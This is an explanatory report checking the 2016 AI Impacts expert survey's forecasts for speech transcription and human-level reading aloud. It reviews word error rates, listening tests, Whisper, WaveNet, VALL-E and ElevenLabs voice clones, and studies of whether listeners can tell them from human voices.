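# How AI researchers' forecasts for speech transcription and reading aloud turned out

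## What the survey asked and how speech systems are measured

Speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, and text-to-speech converts written text into spoken audio. Both feature in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of surveys in which machine learning researchers estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with academic collaborators in 2016 and repeated the speech questions in 2022 and 2023. In 2016, some respondents estimated the probability that AI would be able to do each speech task within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so their answers can now be checked against what speech systems can do.

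### Who answered, and what they read

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers invited, 352 (21%) replied. They answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016, a few months before DeepMind announced its speech generator WaveNet and Microsoft claimed to have matched human transcribers. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about it.

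Part of the questionnaire covered 32 narrow tasks, or "milestones", from folding laundry to winning at poker. Each person received four at random. A computer vision researcher was as likely to get a speech task as someone who built speech systems, so the forecasts represent the views of machine learning researchers in general. Only 33 people made forecasts for the transcription milestone and 43 for the read-aloud milestone.

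The exact wording, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces, matters a good deal for the grading. For transcription, the system has to cope with "a variety of accents in a noisy environment" and do as well as "a typical human". The mention of accents rules out a system that works only for newsreaders. The mention of noise rules out success on clean studio recordings alone. "Typical human" makes the task easier. The yardstick is an ordinary person listening in the same din, not a professional transcriber with good headphones and a rewind button, and ordinary people miss words in a loud bar, more so when the accent is unfamiliar. The machine may miss some too. (The caption to the timeline in the 2017 paper describes every milestone as a match for expert or professional performance, which is stricter than the transcription question that respondents saw.)

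The read-aloud milestone has no such allowance. The system must turn a written passage into a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". Clear but flat reading would not meet that standard. An expert listener presumably knows the signs of synthetic speech, though the question doesn't specify the kind of expertise. "Passage" suggests more than one sentence, and reading a paragraph requires placing emphasis and varying the pace in ways that a single short sentence hardly tests.

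Both questions counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could implement it in under a year, whether or not any lab would want to. A working demonstration is enough to show this, even if nothing is on sale. But it sets only the latest possible date, because if a lab spent eight months building the system, the task was already feasible eight months earlier. The lack of a demonstration proves less, since the labs may have had other priorities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, used the more demanding test of "achieved and made public", so its dates are not directly comparable.

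### Two ways of asking, and an average

The survey asked half of the respondents how likely it was that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). It asked the other half how many years it would be until there was a small (10%), an even (50%) and a high (90%) chance of the task being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The appendix to the 2017 paper lists the horizons as 10, 25 and 50 years, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has 10, 20 and 50 for both speech tasks.

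People answer the two framings differently, even though consistent beliefs would produce matching answers. The fixed-years framing gives a number of years and asks for the probability that the event will happen by then, while the other gives a probability and asks for the number of years. Asked when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing, the median respondent gave 40 years; asked for its probability in 40 years, the median respondent gave 30%. For the narrow tasks, Grace (2017) similarly counted either 16 or 28 of the 32 as more likely than not within ten years, depending on the framing, and took this as a sign that the guesses were "not super reliable", if still better than nothing. The fixed-years framing usually produces later forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same pattern in the 2023 survey and still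 could not tell which framing was more accurate.

The 2017 paper therefore combines the two in an aggregate forecast. For each respondent, the researchers took the three answers and fitted a gamma distribution to them by least squares. This is a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, often used for waiting times. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's fitted probability that the task is feasible within t years, the aggregate is the plain average over all n respondents:

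F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The "median" in the paper's list of milestones is the year when F(t) reaches 50%, not the group's middle answer.

The table gives the 2016 results for both milestones, with dates counted from about the start of June 2016. Every row after the first two shows the median answer within one framing.

| | Transcription | Read-aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 33 | 43 |
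| Aggregate forecast, 50% chance | 7.8 years (early 2024) | 9 years (mid-2025) |
| Fixed probabilities, 10% chance | 5 years (mid-2021) | 5 years (mid-2021) |
| Fixed probabilities, 50% chance | 10 years (mid-2026) | 10 years (mid-2026) |
| Fixed probabilities, 90% chance | 20 years (mid-2036) | 15 years (mid-2031) |
| Fixed years, within 10 years (mid-2026) | 65% | 50% |
| Fixed years, within 20 years (mid-2036) | 95% | 90% |
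| Fixed years, within 50 years (mid-2066) | 99% | 99% |

A single survey yields several forecasts for the same event, which makes it easy to quote whichever suits. For read-aloud, the median answer under both framings puts a 50% chance at ten years, but the aggregate forecast, which averages respondents' curves, reaches 50% at nine. They differ because a very confident answer can raise the average without changing the median. Suppose three respondents put the chance at ten years at 95%, 50% and 30%. The median is 50%, but the average is 58%, so the averaged curve must have crossed 50% before the tenth year.

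For transcription, the fixed-years answers were more optimistic than the fixed-probabilities answers, with a 65% chance at ten years against 50%, the reverse of the usual pattern. If the 33 respondents were divided evenly, each framing had only 16 or 17 people, so a handful of answers could produce such a reversal. The two groups also ranked the tasks differently. Fixed-years respondents gave transcription the better chance at both 10 and 20 years, whereas fixed-probabilities respondents expected read-aloud to reach a 90% chance five years sooner than transcription. Anyone grading the survey has to say which forecast they are using, because the choice moves the due date for transcription by more than two years.

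### Word error rate

Nobody routinely runs the two tests that the survey describes, so most of the evidence on both milestones comes from speech researchers' own measures.

For transcription the standard measure is word error rate (WER). Von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, define it as the smallest number of substituted, deleted and inserted words that separates the machine's output from a reference transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference:

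WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says "um do not take the blue pills tonight" and the machine writes "do not take the blue bills late tonight", it has dropped "um", replaced "pills" with "bills" and added "late". Three errors over eight spoken words give a WER of 37.5%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%, as *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) explains.

WER counts every error equally. If the machine drops only "um" from that sentence, the WER is 12.5% and no reader will mind. Dropping only "not" gives the same WER but turns the sentence into an instruction to take the pills. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of the name "Patrick", which adds the same amount to WER whether it is transcribed as "Patricia" or "playing". A higher WER also doesn't always mean that the transcript lost meaning.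 *WER is Unaware* (2025) includes a patient who, asked about nausea, answers "been feeling fine actually", which the machine transcribes as "it's sitting fine actually". A clinician who compared the two took the same meaning from both. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which WER correlated poorly with people's judgements of transcript quality.

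Spelling conventions also add noise. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its Whisper recogniser, notes that a transcript any human would accept can still have a high WER because of small differences in format. OpenAI therefore ran a normaliser, a program that removes harmless differences before scoring. The researchers built it by looking for cases where the unnormalised WER had penalised Whisper unfairly, so they warned that it might favour Whisper's style. Two published rates for the same recordings may differ only because two teams normalised the text differently.

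Noisy places also tend to have more than one person talking, and the basic WER formula isn't enough for that. A recogniser may get every word right but attribute some to the wrong speaker. Von Neumann and colleagues show that some versions of WER count this as an error and others don't. The right version depends on the use, because people reading live captions can usually see who is talking, while readers of meeting minutes have to rely on the transcript.

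A more basic problem for the survey's question is that a WER alone doesn't compare the machine with a person. Testing whether a machine transcribes "as well as a typical human" requires a person's transcript of the same audio, scored in the same way, and that person will not get 0%. In one collection of recordings for testing speech search, the human-made closed captions had a WER of 10.3%, according to *ASR Metrics*, a slide from NIST, the US standards agency. Captioners work under time pressure and may shorten what they hear, so 10.3% isn't a universal benchmark for people. But it does show that a machine with a 5% error rate may be more accurate than people on one set of recordings and less accurate on another.

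### Listening tests

Researchers ask listeners to rate synthetic speech because two good readers will read the same sentence differently, which leaves no single correct reading against which to count errors. In the most common test, each listener rates recordings for naturalness from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score (MOS). *TTSDS2* (2025), a text-to-speech benchmark, gives typical instructions, in which 1 means completely unnatural speech and 5 means completely natural speech. For a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), each listener hears two recordings and rates one against the other, usually from −3 to 3, with zero for no preference. These methods grew out of telephone engineering. *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), a standard from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is still in force and includes a procedure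 for comparison ratings.

People who rate clips one at a time (MOS) overlook differences that they notice when comparing clips side by side (CMOS), so the choice of measure can decide whether a system seems human. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested four earlier text-to-speech systems on 50 utterances with 20 judges each. The best of them, VITS, had a MOS of 4.49 against 4.52 for human recordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When judges compared VITS directly with the human recordings, its CMOS was −0.19, which was a statistically significant difference.

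Tan and colleagues also proposed that a system has human-level quality on a test set if its scores show no statistically significant difference from those of human recordings. They asked for at least 50 utterances and more than 20 native-speaking judges per utterance, to guard against claims of human-level quality based on tests too small or careless to detect a difference. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, warn reviewers about claims of equivalence for the same reason. They add that "naturalness" means different things to different listeners, that MOS values from separate tests are not comparable, and that the usual MOS test on isolated sentences has become saturated, with the best systems scoring close together near the top of the scale.

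Even a carefully measured CMOS of zero is not enough to meet the milestone as the survey worded it. A zero means that listeners, on average, prefer neither recording. They might still know which one is the machine but like its clear diction as much as the actor's warmth. A direct test would be to play an expert recordings of a voice actor and a machine reading the same passage and ask which is which. If the expert is right only half the time over many trials, they can't tell the recordings apart.

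*Audio Turing Test* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this than a rating scale does. Its 857 listeners, all native Chinese speakers, labeled clips from five text-to-speech systems as human (scored 1), unclear (0.5) or machine (0). The best system averaged about 0.4, well below real human speech, although earlier studies had often rated such systems as nearly indistinguishable from people. Listeners also had to give reasons, and they complained of abrupt intonation, long sentences read word by word without a speaker's small pauses, and emotion that was flat or did not fit the text. The scripts were deliberately hard, with classical poetry and sentences that mixed Chinese and English, so the systems might have scored higher on ordinary prose. But the listeners were crowd workers, and an expert should be harder to fool.

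## Transcription: from Microsoft's 2016 parity claim to Whisper and its successors

In October 2016, about four months after the survey closed, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on telephone calls. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) tested the system on two sets of recorded calls from a 2000 NIST evaluation. In the Switchboard calls, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome calls, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, so their speech is more casual and harder to transcribe.

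The human scores came from an outside firm that already transcribed speech for Microsoft every week. One week, the researchers added the NIST calls to the firm's regular work without comment. One transcriber typed out each recording from scratch and a second corrected the result. These professionals had a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The machine's rates were 5.8% and 11.0% in the revised paper of February 2017.

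People and the machine also made similar mistakes, mostly with short words such as "I" and "and". The main exception was that the machine often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh". People say "uh" to signal that they want to go on talking, and "uh-huh" to encourage the other person to continue. These mix-ups added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

Popular Science's *A Speech Recognition System Has Reached Human Parity* described the system as able to discern words as clearly as two people in conversation. That claim went far beyond the actual result, a win on two sets of phone calls, and even that result soon came into question.

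### What the critics found

IBM's speech researchers thought 5.9% was a suspiciously high error rate for human transcribers. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three experienced transcribers work on the same calls and a fourth check the results. The three listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of it.

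| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The two companies' human scores differ most on CallHome, largely because Microsoft's transcribers left out more words. They dropped "I" 73 times, against 20 times for IBM's best transcriber. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They also pointed out that the standard training data includes speech from 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers.

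For the survey's purposes, Microsoft's baseline is arguably the better one, since a typical human doesn't play a phone call four times. But the choice of recordings rules out the 2016 result. Hannun (2017), in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, noted that the Switchboard speakers are native English speakers, mostly American, each recorded on a separate microphone with little background noise. Hannun compared the parity claim to judging a self-driving car after a sunny day in one town without traffic. Microsoft's researchers didn't really disagree. The project's web page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, describes Switchboard as "high signal-to-noise speech between strangers" and lists noisy places and meetings with several speakers among the harder cases. Hannun also objected that machines distorted the meaning more often than human transcribers did.

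Accents also make it harder to set a human baseline. In an earlier test by the Chinese company Baidu, human transcribers did worse on non-American accents. Hannun attributed this to most of the transcribers being American. Listeners from the speaker's own region would presumably have done better. So there is no single "typical human" score on accented speech, and a machine trained on many accents has an advantage over a listener who grew up with one.

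Complaints about everyday performance continued for years. Beaver's 2022 column in *AI Magazine*, *Is AI at human parity yet?*, called the 2016 claims "an uncashed check" for many users. Beaver collected error rates of 10–14% for commercial services on YouTube clips, 32–59% for non-native speakers, and 78–89% for people with speech disorders. Most of these figures lack a human score on the same audio, so they don't directly measure the gap between machines and people. But Beaver suggested that readers test this themselves by joining a video call with several non-native speakers, turning on live transcription, and comparing it with what they understood.

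### How Whisper works

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. Its developers wanted a recogniser that would work on unfamiliar recordings, which earlier systems handled badly. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, uses LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, to illustrate the problem. In 2015 Baidu's system had an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, against 5.8% for people, and by 2021 the best systems had reached 1.4%. Yet on other recordings, systems trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person. Radford and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair to people, because a human transcriber usually takes the test without practice, while the machine has trained on many hours of recordings just like those in the test.

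They therefore trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and tested it on collections it had not trained on. The training is called "weakly supervised" because the transcripts were whatever people had posted with the audio, and nobody had checked them all. Many were produced by other speech recognisers, and Whisper could have learned their mistakes, so the researchers filtered these out by looking for signs such as text entirely in capitals or without commas.

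Whisper processes audio in 30-second pieces. It converts each piece into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every hundredth of a second. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then turns the spectrogram into text. Its encoder converts the spectrogram into a numerical summary of the sounds, and its decoder writes the transcript one word fragment at a time, using that summary and the text so far. For longer recordings, Whisper predicts when each stretch of speech ends and uses that prediction to choose where the next 30-second piece starts.

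The decoder is in effect a language model that also takes audio as input, so when a passing lorry drowns out a word, it can use the surrounding words to guess what was said. Some guesses have no basis in the recording. During development, Whisper often added plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many of the online transcripts it was trained on include names that can't be worked out from the audio. OpenAI fixed this with a short round of extra training on transcripts without names.

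More training data reduced errors sharply at first, then only slightly. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on about 3,400 hours of audio, its average error rate on English was 30.5%. With about 54,000 hours the rate fell to 10.9%, and with the full 680,000 it fell only to 9.9%. They suggested that English recognition might be levelling off because it was approaching human accuracy.

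### Whisper's results

The benefit of all this data is clearest when Whisper is compared with a version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 recogniser trained on LibriSpeech. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on the clean audiobook recordings. On recordings of dinner parties, wav2vec 2.0 got 65.8% of the words wrong and Whisper 25.5%. For meetings recorded with one distant microphone, the figures were 67.6% and 36.4%. For interviews from a collection of African American speech, they were 35.6% and 16.2%. That is a large improvement, but without matching interviews with white speakers it doesn't show whether a racial gap remains.

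To compare Whisper with human transcribers, Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, to five transcription services. Four of the services used only human transcribers, and their error rate was a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its error rate was 1.15 points lower than Whisper's. Since these were professionals, Whisper probably already transcribed such recordings better than a typical person. But the test was small and didn't measure performance on noisy or accented speech separately.

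The OpenAI team tested noise separately by adding either hiss or the chatter of a pub to audiobook recordings. Researchers describe noise levels by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with that of the noise in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At 10 dB the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times as powerful. Hannun gives −5 dB as a level that can occur in a moving car, where people can still talk without much trouble. In light noise, at 40 dB, many of the 14 rival systems beat Whisper because they had trained on the same audiobooks. When pub noise brought the ratio below 10 dB, Whisper beat all of them. No people took this test, so it compared Whisper only with other machines.

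### Machines against listeners in noise

The experiment that best matches the survey's question combined foreign accents with noise. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) compared four recognisers with human listeners on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language. Whisper was the only recogniser to perform "at or above human listener accuracy". Its answers differed from the listeners', especially in heavier noise, so it made different kinds of mistakes.

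Later the same year, Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British listeners against Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in pub noise and in a steady hiss with the pitch profile of speech. Some of the speakers wore face masks. The largest Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, and every other system did worse than the listeners. In pub noise, the largest Whisper model matched the listeners, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study. The sentences gave few clues from one word to the next, so Whisper could not have relied on guessing from context alone.

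According to the summary, listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down fragments, while Whisper was more likely to produce a complete, grammatical sentence with completely wrong information in the gaps. Readers can see that a fragment is missing something, but an invented phrase looks like the rest of the transcript. Fragments are therefore the safer error in a doctor's notes or a court record.

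Other experiments put Whisper slightly or far below people, depending on the conditions. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* places modern recognisers between people with normal hearing and people with mild impairment. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, found something similar using the sentences that hearing clinics use. They measured the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. On unpredictable American English sentences without echo, the largest Whisper model performed like a person with mild hearing loss, although they estimated that it could beat people with normal hearing on other American English material. Echoing rooms were much harder for Whisper. With German speech, the gap between Whisper and people grew to at least 5.9 dB, so Whisper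 needed the speech to be nearly four times as powerful relative to the noise.

People may also have an advantage in heavy noise. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played Arabic sentences over the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At +10 dB, 20 students with normal hearing got 95% of the words right and Whisper got above 90%. At −10 dB, the students got 60% and Whisper 55%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the students could replay each sentence as often as they liked. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the overall error rates don't match the averages of the rates for the two types of sentence. Aldholmi also says the result from Kim and colleagues held only when the noise was fairly mild, which is a narrower claim than the one in their abstract.

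The gap between human listeners and machines was widest when voices overlapped. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that listeners repeated a target speaker's sentence with 92% accuracy on average, while a recogniser's transcripts were largely unintelligible and often mixed the two speakers' words. Only nine volunteers took part, and the recogniser may have been weak, since it got more than 80% of words wrong in heavy noise, far more than Whisper did with Arabic. Its accuracy on overlapping speech improved significantly when the researchers first separated the voices with another program.

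### Systems in 2026

Most of these experiments used Whisper, which by 2026 had many newer competitors. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tested 41 systems and found that background music had almost stopped being a problem. The top ten had error rates of 2.6–4.0% on speech over music, but 12.5–19.5% on speech over noise. Non-native accents also remained harder to transcribe than native ones, and joyful or laughing speech was harder than angry or fearful speech, perhaps because training recordings contain too little joy and laughter.

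The topic of a recording can affect transcription accuracy as much as the sound does. In *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), Google's Chirp 3 had an error rate of 6.3% on one English topic and 27.6% on another. The recordings included natural background noise and some overlapping speech, but the researchers had left out any that were largely unintelligible.

People make errors in noise too, so these rates alone don't show that the machines do worse than people. In Aldholmi's experiment, the students got 12% of words wrong at +5 dB, though on different recordings.

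The same goes for differences between groups of speakers. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes large and uneven drops in accuracy for groups such as children, older adults and people with foreign accents. Human listeners may also find some of those voices difficult. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children and older adults, and on Flemish, the Dutch spoken in Belgium. The machines performed about as well as the listeners and sometimes better. The results are preliminary and depended partly on the choice of recordings, but they suggest that a recogniser can be less accurate for some groups than for others and still match a typical listener on each.

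### When machines reached the milestone

If the milestone means matching a typical listener on average, machines had reached it by February 2024, when Kim and colleagues published their results on accented speech in noise. Patman and Chodroff added support that November with different listeners and more realistic noise. Even if Whisper's advantage over listeners disappears in very heavy noise, the answer doesn't change much, because the survey question was about a noisy environment in general. The true date is probably earlier, because the question was about when a lab could build such a system, and OpenAI had released the first Whisper models in September 2022. A reasonable estimate is late 2022 to early 2024.

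By December 2026, nobody had demonstrated a system that matched a typical listener in every accent and every kind of noise. Systems fell short most clearly in echoing rooms and when voices overlapped. The evidence on both problems comes from older or unnamed systems, though, and a well-funded lab that set out to fix them might succeed within a year. Matching a typical listener on average is closer to what the survey asked, because a typical human doesn't understand every accent in every kind of noise either.

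## Reading aloud: from WaveNet to ElevenLabs and current voices

Until 2016, most synthetic voices came from one of two methods. Concatenative systems cut a speaker's recordings into small pieces and rearranged them, which could leave audible joins. Parametric systems predicted features of the voice, such as pitch, and rebuilt the sound from those, which often made it muffled.

In September 2016, about three months after the survey closed, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way to generate the sound wave directly. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that produces audio one sample at a time. A sample is a single measurement of the wave, and a second of speech contains at least 16,000 of them. The network learns the probability of a whole recording x₁, …, x_T as a product:

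p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of the next sample given all the samples before it. WaveNet calculates a probability for each of 256 possible values of the next sample, picks one, adds it to the input and repeats the process. A separate program analyses the text and supplies the speech sounds and their stress. In practice, the network could use only about the last quarter of a second of sound, which was too little to set the intonation of a whole sentence. WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words until the researchers added another model to predict the pitch.

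Paid listeners rated 100 sentences for naturalness. In US English, WaveNet scored a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.21, compared with 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for recordings of the professional speaker whose voice it had learned. WaveNet thus halved the gap between machine and human, from 0.69 to 0.34. In Mandarin, the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

Google's next system, Tacotron 2, no longer needed the separate text analysis. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system splits the job between two networks. The first takes the text letter by letter and predicts a spectrogram, the same kind of chart Whisper takes as input. The second, a modified WaveNet, turns the spectrogram into sound. Tacotron 2 had a MOS of 4.53 against 4.58 for the recordings, a difference within the margin of error.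 But when raters heard the two side by side, they preferred the recordings by a small but statistically significant 0.27 points. In their comments, they mostly cited occasional mispronunciations.

Shen and colleagues judged that 23 sentences in another set of 100 had unnatural prosody, such as stress on the wrong word or an odd pitch. That rate is tolerable in a test of single sentences, but it would spoil a long reading. If such errors occurred at random, a ten-sentence passage would have a more than 90% chance of containing at least one.

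Two-part systems also have a built-in weakness, because the spectrograms they predict are smoother and less detailed than those of real speech. NaturalSpeech, which Microsoft researchers published in May 2022, removes the spectrogram as a middle step and trains all its parts together. One part compresses real recordings into a compact code, and another learns to rebuild the sound from it. A third learns to predict the code from text, so the system can speak new sentences. When listeners compared NaturalSpeech with human recordings, its average score (CMOS) was −0.01, where 0 means no preference, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.69).

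Tan and colleagues therefore said that NaturalSpeech had reached human-level quality, by a definition they had proposed in the same paper. They limited the claim to the test set, sentences read by one woman, and left expressive voices and long audiobook readings to future work. Some of the human recordings had strange rhythms, and the judges were allowed to leave those out. With those recordings included, NaturalSpeech scored 0.09 points better than the human reader.

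### Copying a voice from a short sample

NaturalSpeech learned its one voice from about 24 hours of recordings, but Microsoft's VALL-E, released in January 2023, could copy a stranger's voice from three seconds. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) describes a system in which an audio codec, a program that compresses sound, first turns speech into a sequence of codes from a fixed list. Given the text and the codes of the three-second sample, VALL-E predicts the codes that should come next, much as a language model predicts words, and the codec turns the predicted codes back into sound. The developers trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech, hundreds of times more than earlier systems had used. It copied the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room as well as the voice.

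VALL-E was also unreliable. Its speech could become unstable if it picked each code at random according to its probability, but if it picked only from the most likely codes, it could get stuck in a loop and produce endless silence. VALL-E 2 usually picks from the most likely codes, but if its pick has come up too often in the last ten steps, it picks again at random from a wider range, which breaks the loop.

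Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) announced in *VALL-E 2* that their system was the first of its kind to reach "human parity". In their main listening test, 20 native speakers of American English compared it with real recordings in 40 cases and gave it a CMOS of +0.033. The original VALL-E, retrained for the comparison, scored −0.268. Chen and colleagues counted any score above zero as parity, but the test fell slightly short of the minimum that Tan and colleagues had recommended two years earlier, and the clips lasted only four to ten seconds. The same listeners also rated VALL-E 2's voice as more like the speaker's sample (4.61 out of 5) than another real recording of that speaker (4.13). A person's voice varies from one recording to the next, while a machine copying a sample can stay close to it, so a high similarity rating is weak evidence that listeners would mistake the copy for a person.

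Microsoft had no plans to release VALL-E 2, so outside researchers mostly tested other voices.

### ElevenLabs

Many of them chose ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices. In 2023 it opened a public beta of its platform to let writers and publishers narrate long texts. Its current model, Eleven v4, dates from September 2026. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026), the company says the model works out the tone, pace and emotion of a reading from the text itself. Users can also direct it with instructions in brackets, such as to laugh or sound sleepy.

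According to the same announcement, Eleven v4 ranks first among text-to-speech models at Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and listeners in blind tests preferred it to competing models about 75% of the time. These results are good evidence that it leads the market, but weak evidence about the milestone, because they compare it only with other machines. The comparisons of ElevenLabs' voices with human voices come from university studies of earlier models.

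### Can listeners tell?

A synthetic voice can be rated almost as natural as human recordings and still be recognisable when people listen for the difference. VITS, an older system, had almost the same MOS as human recordings in Tan and colleagues' tests. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people tried to identify speech that VITS had generated in English or Mandarin, using the same English voice as Tan and colleagues. People who heard one clip at a time were right 70% of the time. Those who heard the real and synthetic versions of a sentence together identified the synthetic one 86% of the time.

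Newer voices are harder to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans and asked 300 listeners whether individual clips were real. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The lower figure is more relevant here, since the milestone is about reading aloud. For the unscripted clips, the clone read out a transcript of a person's improvised speech, so listeners may have noticed the difference between talking and reading.

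*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports the result closest to a pass. In October 2024, 50 British listeners heard single sentences from 40 real speakers and from ElevenLabs clones of the same speakers. They judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 72% and 70%. The new listeners judged only 39% of ElevenLabs' "generic" voices, which its software generates from a description of age, sex and accent, to be human.

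The researchers regenerated any cloned sentence that had an obvious fault, and they removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones. This may partly explain why their listeners did worse than those of Barrington and colleagues. The researchers also gave the cloning software about four minutes of each person's speech, while Barrington and colleagues used only two short recordings. The extra care seems fair for the survey's purposes, since a well-funded lab could take at least as much. But it means the result describes the best the software could do, and a caller or customer might hear something worse.

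All these figures depend partly on how suspicious listeners are, because anyone who calls every clip fake will get every fake right. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that listeners have become more suspicious. In 2021, they correctly identified 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. In a study five years later, with 1,768 participants and 138 speech generators, they correctly identified 71.2% of fakes but only 64.1% of real clips. They had the most trouble with fakes from commercial services, identifying 61.3% of them.

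Averaging the two rates corrects for how suspicious a listener is, because someone who can't hear any difference will average about 50% whether they trust every voice or no voice.

| Test, with clips heard one at a time | Synthetic clips judged correctly | Real clips judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, VITS | 73% | 68% | 70% |
| Barrington and colleagues, ElevenLabs clones | 61% | 67% | 64% |
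| Lavan and colleagues, clones, first experiment | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, second experiment | 30% | 72% | 51% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices, second experiment | 61% | 72% | 67% |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, commercial voices | 61% | 64% (all real clips) | 63% |

Only the clones in Lavan and colleagues' experiments come close to 50%. Listeners in the second experiment could still tell clones from people very slightly but significantly better than chance (p = 0.018), though few of them would have noticed that they could.

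*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) reports a result that looks far more dramatic than any in the table, but it comes from just five fully synthetic recordings. Listeners correctly identified these as fully synthetic only 8.3% of the time. They could also classify speech as partly synthetic, so they could notice something artificial and still give the wrong answer. They rated the fully synthetic recordings lowest for quality, which suggests that they did hear a difference.

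### Actors, passages and experts

The survey's standard, a comparison with a voice actor, is higher than any these experiments tested. WaveNet and Tacotron 2 were compared with professional speakers, but most of the human voices in recent studies were not voice actors'. VALL-E 2 was compared with recordings from LibriVox, whose volunteers record audiobooks, and the speakers in Barrington and colleagues' study were members of the public who recorded themselves through a website. An ordinary person reading a sentence off a screen can sound stiff, which makes the comparison easier for the machine.

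Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) used actors as impersonators in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. They made fake political speeches, some with synthetic audio and some with an actor's voice, and people found the synthetic versions harder to recognise as fake. The result is striking, but it concerns impersonation, where copying a particular voice matters more than reading well.

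The survey question was also about a passage, but most of the evidence comes from single sentences, which give a listener fewer chances to catch a mistake. Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips were easier to judge, which is consistent with this, although their longer clips were also more often unscripted.

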